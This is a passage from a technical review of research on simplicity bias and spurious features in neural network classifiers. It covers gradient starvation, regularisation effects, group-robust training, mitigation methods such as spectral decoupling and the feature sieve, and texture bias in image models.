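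In the two-weight example, further training corrects the mistake. As the majority's scores rise, q shrinks for those examples but stays large for the minority, which pushes the core weight up and the spurious weight down. With a step size of 0.1, the classifier labels the minority examples correctly after roughly 90 steps. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier comes to depend on the core feature alone, which separates the two classes perfectly.

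This correction requires minority examples. If α = 1, every step is proportional to (1, 2), and the spurious weight remains twice the core weight no matter how long training lasts. A new example in which the two features disagree then has y·f proportional to 1 − 4 = −3. Shah and colleagues' main experiments also had no training examples in which the simple feature disagreed with the complex ones.

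### Gradient starvation

The shrinking factor q can also stop a network from learning a feature at all. When the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 50%, q is 0.5. At 99% it is 0.01, so the example contributes one-fiftieth as much to the gradient. If a simple feature brings most examples to 99%, little gradient remains for learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and described it for features that differ in how often they occur, where learning the common features reduces the gradient available for learning rarer ones.

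*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the effect with points in a plane. The two classes form interlocking crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary between them. When the crescents are moved just far enough apart for a straight line to pass between them, the network instead learns a nearly straight boundary that uses only the horizontal position and passes very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser do not restore the curve. A boundary this close to the data could make the network easier to attack.

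They formally define feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger in the data makes the fully trained network respond less to j. In a simplified setting, they prove that this happens whenever two features differ in strength and the same examples contain both. The proof treats the network as a linear function of its weights, which is approximately true only for very wide networks.

Starvation is harmful when the strong feature is spurious. When the strong feature is also reliable on new data, starvation helps by keeping the network from relying on weak features that would lead it to overfit.

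If starvation is the cause, a network should go on to learn a complex feature when the simple one leaves errors. Du (2023) tested this in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* by pairing each digit with two kinds of photograph. The digit one, for example, always appeared with a car or a cat, and the label depended on the photograph. The network learned both features. On new combinations, it used the digit to narrow the label to two options and the photograph to choose between them. It labelled 99.7% of the images containing a one as either "car" or "cat". When the photograph showed a dog, which had never appeared with a one in training, the network labelled the image "cat" 99% of the time.

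### Memorising the exceptions

Waterbirds also contains exceptions, but Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that fitted them and still relied on the background. Unlike the inputs in the two-weight example, real images contain many incidental details that a network can use to fit each exception separately.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this failure in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) by adding noise to the two-feature setting. Each input had a core feature of size 1, a spurious feature of size 10 that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes through the data, then tested it on data in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

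The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, with a loss of about one billionth, but less than 40% on the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the new examples in which the spurious feature pointed to the correct label and on about 30% of the others. Using the core feature alone would have given 100% accuracy on all the examples.

When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the max-margin solution. This is the classifier with the smallest weights, in the ℓ2 norm, that gives every example a y·f of at least 1, where y is the label and f is the classifier's output. A feature of size 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect as a feature of size 1, so relying on the larger, spurious feature keeps the weights small. The classifier must still fit the examples where the spurious feature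 points to the wrong label, but it can use the noise to do this with little additional weight.

The classifier can add up the noise patterns of the exceptions, each multiplied by its label, and use the total as extra weights. Each exception's own noise is part of the total, so its score moves in the right direction by an amount proportional to d, the number of input dimensions. The noise in other examples matches the total only by chance, so their scores change by an amount that grows as √d. When d is large enough, the classifier can therefore fit the exceptions without misclassifying the other examples. The extra weights don't help with new exceptions, because their noise is different.

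Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature when the exceptions are few enough, the spurious feature is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen without overparameterisation, since their classifier had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. An ℓ2 penalty did not remove the reliance on the spurious feature, and neural networks trained on similar data showed it too.

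This result partly supports the reviewer's suspicion about cross-entropy. Larger scores can always reduce the loss further, even when the majority's scores are far larger than the minority's. In the same linear setting, a classifier that gives every training example the same value of y·f must use only the core feature.

### How predictive and how available a feature is

A feature's influence depends on both how reliably it indicates the label and how readily a network extracts it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. In the two-weight example, α sets the spurious feature's predictivity and β_s sets its availability. The core feature is more predictive (100% against 90%), but the spurious feature is twice as large and initially has more influence.

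Hermann and colleagues varied features' availability and predictivity independently in artificial data and found that networks can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one. With more natural images, standard vision networks relied on non-core features more than the features' predictivity justified. According to their theory, this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units but not in a linear network. A linear model can still acquire such a bias under some conditions, as Puli and colleagues' classifier does.

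A feature's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate outside designed datasets. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a spurious feature while changing how often it matched the label, and found that measured availability rose with the correlation. When a dataset has several shortcuts, the measure also cannot detect one that the network learns after another. Simplicity is thus one of several reasons a network learns a feature early, along with size and frequency.

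### A proof for a core feature that is harder to learn

In the two-weight example, both features are linear, so the core feature is smaller but no more complex than the spurious one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case in which the core feature is more complex. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match (exclusive-or, or XOR), so neither entry alone gives any information about the label. The third entry is a spurious feature that equals the label except in a share λ of examples, and the remaining entries are noise. A two-layer ReLU network learns by ordinary SGD, with new examples at every step.

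Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious entry takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output.
2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule can also grow exponentially, but each step adds a fixed amount to the spurious weights as well, and the corresponding amount for XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction is simply the third entry.
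3. For most of the training run, the majority examples have high scores and produce little gradient. The spurious weights grow more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights is exponentially suppressed.

As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the minority. This happens even when there are enough training examples that the network would learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. Unlike earlier proofs, including the one for gradient starvation, this one does not replace the network with a linear approximation.

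The theorem requires the minority to be extremely rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. If λ stays constant, the spurious weights eventually grow too large and begin to fall, because the errors on the minority outweigh the remaining gains on the majority. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the network then learned XOR and classified both groups correctly, but some hidden units still responded to the third entry, the spurious feature, while others responded to XOR.

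In a simplified model of one hidden unit, the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ) once the spurious weight has levelled off, where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so recovery is more than four times slower at 1%. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not extended this calculation to a whole network.

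### When more data makes a complex feature worthwhile

The amount of training data can also change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending the training labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the images. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels, then supplies the information that the rule leaves out. This is the minimum description length principle. For N examples, the expected total is

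L(p) + N × H(p),

where L(p) is the cost of describing rule p and H(p) is the average number of bits per label that are still needed once the rule is known.

Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while a rule based on the bird takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 600 bits for the background rule and 1,200 for the bird rule, so the background rule gives the shorter description. With 10,000 examples, the totals are 5,100 and 2,100, so the bird rule does. The totals are equal at 2,500 examples, where using 0.4 fewer bits per label offsets the 1,000 extra bits needed to describe the bird rule.

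Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) for a real network by training it on increasing amounts of data and adding up its excess loss on each new batch until it has fully learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Shah and colleagues instead measure simplicity by counting linear pieces, although the two measures may often agree.

The researchers tested the theory by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. The digit's shape was the core feature, and colour was a simple spurious one. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the networks switched with less data, as the theory predicts.

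In other tests, more data eventually made the networks less robust. The images came from several artificial sources, each with its own set of small watermarks in the rightmost column of pixels. The watermarks predicted the training labels better than shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which would mislead them on images from a new source. The switch took more data when there were more patterns to memorise. Across both kinds of test, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

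More data therefore helps when the core feature is the best predictor but is hard to learn. It can harm robustness when a complex spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. In that case, simplicity bias keeps the network from relying on the spurious feature while the dataset is small.

The theory may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks stopped at 95% accuracy when perfect features were available. The noisy linear feature was uninformative about the label in 10% of examples, which leaves about 0.1 bits per label to encode, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. Ignoring the perfect features would give a shorter total description if a seven-slab rule took more than 4,000 extra bits to describe compared with the linear one. Shah and colleagues did not measure that difference.

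Marty and colleagues' theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, so it predicts abrupt switches from one feature to another. But their networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point. The theory probably fits photographs less well, because they contain many features that each partly predict the label, and a network can combine them.

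## How do network size, regularisation and training method change reliance on spurious features?

### Larger networks

Reweighting, a common remedy for spurious features, multiplies the loss on rare examples, such as waterbirds on land, so that every group counts equally in training. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that reweighting helps small models much more than large ones. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious feature in CelebA, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

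As the reweighted models grew, their average accuracy improved but their worst-group accuracy fell, from 74.4% to below 40% on CelebA and from 73.4% to at most 57.6% on Waterbirds.

The explanation is that relying on a spurious feature can leave a large model with fewer examples to memorise. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training images show birds on their usual background and 50 do not, and that the bird is hard to make out in some pictures, so a rule based on the bird gets 100 images wrong. A model that fits every training image must memorise 100 of them if it uses the bird, but only 50 if it uses the background. Memorising more images requires larger weights, and training favours solutions with small weights, so a large model uses the background.

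Reweighting does little to change this. Once a model fits every example, all the losses are close to zero, so multiplying some of them by a large constant has little effect. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so it can lower the reweighted loss only by using the bird.

Subsampling, which discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, works better for large models. In the example above, this leaves 50 images of each kind. A model that uses the bird must then memorise about 10 images, while one that uses the background must still memorise 50. On CelebA, subsampling leaves 1,387 images in each of four groups, in total 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these images reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy.

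Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training, without reweighting, in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* and came to a more favourable view of model size. They varied the depth and width of several families of image network and of BERT, a language model. Some models started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on a different, larger dataset.

Larger models had similar or higher worst-group accuracy in these experiments. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds, where a ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. They also did better on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature there is the presence of words such as "never", which are common in the contradictions. Size made little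 difference on CelebA or in models trained from random weights.

These findings are compatible. Under ordinary training, models of every size tend to do badly on the worst group, so a larger model can't do much worse. Reweighting improves small models, but making them larger removes the improvement. Pham and colleagues recommend large pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, and group DRO when they are available.

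Pretraining on a very large dataset does not ensure that a model ignores backgrounds. Fazla and Hashemi looked for pairs of Waterbirds images that CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, represents as similar. In the pairs they show, the backgrounds match even where the birds differ a lot. A few chosen pairs don't show how often this happens or how much it affects CLIP's accuracy.

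### Weight penalties and linear regression

Weight decay makes a function simpler in the sense of having smaller weights. It can also create reliance on a spurious feature where there was none, as a two-weight calculation shows. Let the core feature c and the spurious feature s each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the label equal c. A linear model predicts w_c·c + w_s·s, and training minimises

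average of (w_c·c + w_s·s − c)² + λ(w_c² + w_s²).

With unlimited data, the solution is

w_c = (1 + λ − α²)/D and w_s = αλ/D, where α = 0.8 and D = (1 + λ)² − α².

| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Without a penalty, the model uses only the core feature. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large weight, and the model shifts part of its reliance to the correlated spurious feature. The spurious weight is largest at λ = 0.6. Above that, both weights shrink, but the model's relative reliance on the spurious feature keeps rising.

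In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove the general version for features made up of many numbers. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace an input's core part with one from an unrelated example and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the spurious part, and it equals 0.8 × w_s in the calculation above.

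When labels are noisy and data are limited, some penalty usually improves predictions on new data of the same kind. In their main result, Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough examples and uncorrelated core inputs, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in the range where the covariance is above zero and still rising. Someone who tunes weight decay on ordinary test data will therefore choose a value that makes the model rely on the spurious feature. The feature is useful on those data, since a blue background helps to identify boats if most boats in the test set have one.

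The simplicity of a spurious feature also affects how much a model relies on it. In this work, a feature is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions. When the researchers made the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 boat and truck photographs less simple, by spreading their variation more evenly over all directions, the model relied on the backgrounds less.

Overparameterised models can have the same problem without any explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli studied a network with one hidden layer in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training changes only the output weights. When the number of hidden units p is much larger than the number of examples n, this network makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

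λ̃ = (2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²p)) × λ,

where 2d is the number of inputs, μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function and μ̃ the non-linear part. The first term remains when λ is zero. In their simulations it was about 0.05 for a tanh network and about 0.005 for a network with a nearly linear activation function. The tanh network relied on the spurious feature without any weight decay, and the nearly linear one hardly did.

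Since the first term does not depend on p, the result does not imply that reliance keeps growing as the network gets wider. The result is exact only for networks whose first layer is not trained. The researchers also trained both layers of a ReLU network on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, and the network still relied on the spurious feature when λ was close to zero.

### Regularisation with a worst-group objective

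Regularisation has a different effect when training aims to lower the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO, which trains networks this way, on three datasets with strong weight decay and with early stopping, which ends training after a small fixed number of passes through the data. Early stopping also favours simple functions, because networks learn those first. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples.

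| Dataset | Training objective | Usual settings | Strong weight decay | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average loss | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group loss | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Average loss | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | Worst-group loss | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Average loss | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI | Worst-group loss | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

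Under the usual settings, changing the training objective made no difference on CelebA and little on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example satisfies both objectives, even if it does so by memorising the exceptions.

Strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting every training example. Under the average loss, misclassifying the exceptions adds the least loss because they are rare. On Waterbirds, a network could misclassify all 56 waterbirds on land and lose just 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy. With strong weight decay, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Because regularisation also made memorisation harder, most of group DRO's accuracy carried over to new images.

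Networks still generalise less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds network with strong weight decay and group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant, so that small groups get more weight in training. The kind of regularisation also matters, since stronger weight decay did not help BERT on MultiNLI but early stopping did.

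Treating groups equally may not lead to equal accuracy, even when no spurious feature is involved. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) built a two-class task from two equally large groups of CIFAR-100 photographs. The easy group required distinguishing flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard group required distinguishing medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Knowing a photograph's group did not help predict its label.

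The gap in accuracy between the easy group and the hard one was larger when one network was trained on both than when a separate network was trained on each, because the shared network learned the easy group at the expense of the hard one. The gap was widest a few steps into training, then narrowed slightly and levelled off. Stopping very early can therefore leave the harder group worse off even when the data are balanced.

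Group DRO and subsampling also require someone to identify the spurious feature and label the groups. Fazla and Hashemi tried to find a balanced subset without such labels. Their method first trains a network with extra weight on the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly those where the spurious feature points to the right label. It then trains a second network with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its scores. Repeating the first network's predictions barely lowers the second network's loss, so the second network learns mainly from the core feature. The losses of the two networks give each image separate difficulty scores for its spurious and core features, which the method uses to choose the images to keep. Ordinary training on a chosen 10% of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33% compared with ordinary training on the full dataset.

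### Spectral decoupling

Other methods try to make the network learn the more complex features that simplicity bias would lead it to ignore. *Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the output. For two classes, with a score f and a label y of +1 or −1, the loss for one example is

log(1 + exp(−y·f)) + (λ/2)f².

Without the penalty, increasing y·f always lowers the loss. The penalty limits this, so the score that minimises each example's loss is the one where 1/(1 + exp(y·f)) = λ·y·f, or about 1.6 for λ = 0.1. In the two-weight classifier from the previous section, only the core feature can give every example that score. *Gradient Starvation* argues more generally that, in a network treated as a linear function of its weights, the penalty stops the learning of one feature from interfering with the learning of another.

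In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so no method could exceed 75%, and a network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, compared with 87.8% for group DRO, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

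The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the spurious feature. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both it and the ordinary network relied on the colour and scored 9.4%. The network with spectral decoupling was less confident in those predictions, which allowed the digit's shape to outweigh the colour when both were present.

These gains depended on careful tuning. The researchers chose the settings for the coloured digits using the test data, and on CelebA they used a variant with four constants. Choosing the constants can build in information about which feature to trust.

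Spectral decoupling also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD from 30.1% to 67.7%, without reducing accuracy on clean images. A stronger attack might have lowered both figures. Strong weight decay limits the size of the network's weights, while spectral decoupling limits the size of its outputs. Limiting the outputs does not require a simple function, since a network can use many features and still give moderate scores.

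### The feature sieve

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, remove easily computed features from the early layers so that later layers have to find others. They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two operations:

1. The main network trains as usual. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate layer's values, without changing the main network.
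2. At regular intervals, the auxiliary network's weights stay fixed while the layers below it change until its predictions are equally split among all the classes. This erases the information it was using.

A small auxiliary network near the input can find only simple features, so its size and position control which features the sieve removes. The researchers choose both by accuracy on validation data (examples held back for this purpose), without having to specify the spurious feature.

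On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary ImageNet networks misclassify, the sieve reached 39.98% accuracy, compared with 35.97% for the best earlier method tested and 24.9% for ordinary training. Accuracy also improved on images resembling the training data, from 90.8% under ordinary training to 97.8%. On CelebA images where hair colour and gender did not follow the usual pattern, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 88.0%.

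The sieve worked less well on Shah and colleagues' pairs of digits and photographs. Tiwari and Shenoy set it to favour the photograph and then randomised the digit. Accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. When they randomised the photograph instead, accuracy fell to chance, so the sieve had stopped the network from using the digit, but the network had still learned little about the photographs. In a simpler test with coloured digits, the sieve raised accuracy from shape alone from 57.0% to 99.5%. Removing a simple feature can therefore help a network use a complex one, but only if the network is able to learn the complex feature.

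### Training diverse models

When two features predict the training labels equally well, the data cannot show which one the task is about. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, therefore train many classifiers that rely on different features, and choose among them afterwards. All the classifiers can share one network that extracts features from the image. For each pair of classifiers, the training loss includes a penalty equal to

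∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

summed over the training examples. Here h is the extracted features and ∇g is the gradient of a classifier's highest score with respect to h, which indicates the features that affect its answer. If two classifiers respond to the same features, their gradients point in similar directions and the penalty is large. For linear classifiers, the gradients are simply the weight vectors.

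The researchers tested the idea on collages of four small pictures, one of them a handwritten digit. Each picture predicted the label. They trained 32 networks with standard regularisers in each experiment and ran each experiment five times. Every network used only the digit and did no better than chance when the label depended on one of the other pictures. The penalty is meant to produce classifiers that use those pictures too. Someone must then choose a classifier using information from outside the training set, such as a few examples in which the usual correlations do not hold.

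Tiwari and Shenoy compare the diverse models with the feature sieve on BAR, a dataset of six human activities whose typical backgrounds in the training images are replaced by different ones in the test images. When the validation images resembled the training images, accuracy was 35.3% for ordinary training, 64.4% for the diverse models and 65.8% for the sieve. When the validation images came from the test set, the figures were 51.9%, 67.1% and 72.1%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the diverse models used a larger network. The higher scores in the second case suggest that accuracy depends on the images used to choose a model as well as on the training method.

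*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) observes that networks learn the same simple features many times. It adds a regulariser that favours outputs from which the network's features can be recovered, so that the output cannot depend on a few repeated features and discard the rest. The gains over the best earlier methods were at most 3%.

### Retraining only the last layer

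A network may rely on a spurious feature because it never learned the core feature, or because its last layer gives the core feature too little weight. Retraining only the last layer can distinguish the two cases, because that layer can use only features the network already computes.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson retrained only the last layer of networks in *Last Layer Re-training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) summarises the work as showing that ordinary networks still learn core features when they favour spurious ones, and that a little further training on data without the spurious feature efficiently reduces the reliance. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole network, but someone has to supply suitable data.

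Retraining the last layer can only help if information about the core feature reaches it. Tiwari and Shenoy trained linear classifiers on activations from different layers of an ordinary network that had learned from pairs of digits and photographs. Early layers contained some information about the photograph, but later layers suppressed it and kept mainly the digit, so retraining the last layer could recover little. Retraining is more promising for ordinary photographs, where the core and spurious features are less sharply separated and the training data include some exceptions to the spurious correlation.

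### When a stronger correlation helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that imbalanced data were better for small transformers, the type of network used in language models. This is contrary to the assumption behind subsampling and reweighting. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the task was to say whether their sum was odd or even. The spurious feature was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which this feature matched the label, and counted how many of 30 random starts produced a network that at some point classified all 2,048 counterexamples correctly.

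| Share of examples where the spurious feature matches | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The researchers attribute the success of the two-layer networks to shortcut saturation. When the spurious feature is right 90% of the time, the network soon classifies the majority of examples with high confidence, and the misclassified minority then dominates training, as in the two-weight example. By the end, the minority produced a gradient about 17 times as large as the majority's, and in successful networks an attention head had switched from finding the largest number to computing something useful for the sum. The one-layer networks also had a large imbalance, of about nine to one, but kept relying on the spurious feature. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, since the researchers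 did not intervene on the gradients.

At 50%, the two-layer networks failed because they did not learn a hard rule. A misleading correlation cannot be the cause, since the largest number gives no information about the label at that rate. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of how an unequal dataset can help a network discover such a rule than of how to remove a spurious feature from photographs. A related task, with sums divided by three, supports this interpretation. Two-layer networks succeeded in about 90% of runs when the spurious feature matched the label either more or less often than chance, and never when it matched at the chance rate.

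The XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, described in the previous section, gives a similar pattern. In their simplified formula, the weights for the core rule do not grow when exceptions make up half of the data, grow fastest at a moderate imbalance, and grow slowly when exceptions are very rare. Their task and network differ from those of Chou and Hoang, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

More weight decay made the transformers' success less stable. With four times as much, 21 of 30 two-layer networks still reached a perfect score in the 90% setting, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly complete reliance on the spurious feature.

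### Adversarial training

Adversarial training protects a network against small changes to its input, and it can increase reliance on spurious features in the process. Moayeri and colleagues explain this with linear regression. If a model with weights θ makes an error e on some input, an attacker with budget ε can increase the squared error to

(|e| + ε‖θ‖_q)².

The norm q depends on the attack. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the ℓ2 length of the weights, so adversarial training acts much like weight decay and can shift weight to the spurious feature for the same reason. If two features are almost identical, using one with a weight of 1 gives a norm of 1, while using both with weights of 0.5 gives 0.71. When the model uses both, the attacker must divide the budget between them and does less damage.

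For an ℓ∞ attack, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. Splitting the weight gives no protection because the attacker can change every feature by the full ε. But if the spurious feature is three times the size of the core feature, a weight of one-third on it alone produces the same output and reduces the norm to a third. In this analysis, ℓ∞ training therefore increases reliance on a spurious feature only when it has a larger scale than the core feature.

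The researchers then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with two architectures, two attack norms and five perturbation budgets. One test placed objects on backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first to the second measures reliance on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger drop than ordinary networks. For a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

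On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new last layer for these networks. The accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the opposite one was larger for all ten ℓ2-trained networks, and for six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones, than for the ordinary networks.

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, but this does not fully explain the results. On images with added noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact, their accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their ordinary ImageNet accuracy. It fell by more than that on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that breaks the usual correlations by showing household objects in unusual positions and settings.

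A spurious feature can improve robustness to attack if it remains reliable. In a final experiment, the researchers gave CIFAR-10 images from five of the classes a slight red tint and images from the other five a slight green one, with a varying number of exceptions. Networks trained on data with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. Shah and colleagues found, however, that reliance on a simple feature makes a network easier to attack. In their experiments, the simple feature replaced the complex ones, so the attacker had less to change. When a network uses a spurious feature in addition to the core features, the attacker has more to change, but the spurious feature stops helping if its correlation with the class no longer holds.

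## Do image classifiers rely on texture and high-frequency detail?

A researcher can replace a spurious background or tint and see whether a network's answer changes, but an object's texture is harder to separate from the object. Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant, so a network that uses it is not necessarily making a mistake. But people can also recognise an elephant in a line drawing, which has no skin texture. Experiments published in 2018 seemed to show that ordinary networks classify mainly by texture. Later work found that this result depends heavily on the training images and on how researchers measure texture.

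### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, classified the same pictures.

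| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

ImageNet may encourage networks to rely on texture, because they can often classify its photographs from small patches alone. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On the repainted pictures, the patch network's top-five accuracy was 10.0%, while that of a ResNet-50 trained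 on them was 79.0%.

The retrained ResNet-50's cue-conflict decisions matched the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. The network was also more robust to most image distortions, though not to blur. Its top prediction was correct for only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Training on both sets of pictures, then further on the ordinary ones, raised this to 76.7%.

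### The role of data augmentation

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether CNNs find texture inherently easier to learn than shape. In their cleanest test, each image was a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Networks trained to name the large letter were at least as accurate as those trained to name the small one.

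The researchers traced much of the preference for texture to data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training pictures. The standard method crops each picture, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges what remains. This often cuts off the object's outline but leaves its texture. The table shows the effect of adding other alterations to a ResNet-50's training, one group after another.

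| Training | Chose the shape | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Plus colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Plus crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Plus more frequent alterations and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Architecture and training objective had smaller effects. Networks that classified by texture contained more information about shape in their later layers than their answers reflected.

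A network's preference for shape is an imperfect measure of how well it recognises shapes. In the last two steps, this preference rose from 36.1% to 62.2%, but accuracy on sketches hardly changed.

### Problems with the cue-conflict pictures

Style transfer covers the whole picture with the new texture, including the background, so the texture takes up much more of the image than the shape does. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested whether this matters by making the backgrounds white and then gradually restoring the texture. A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores by about as much as training on repainted pictures had.

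*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the texture images also contained colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on a silhouette icon for each category, which may have steered them towards shape.

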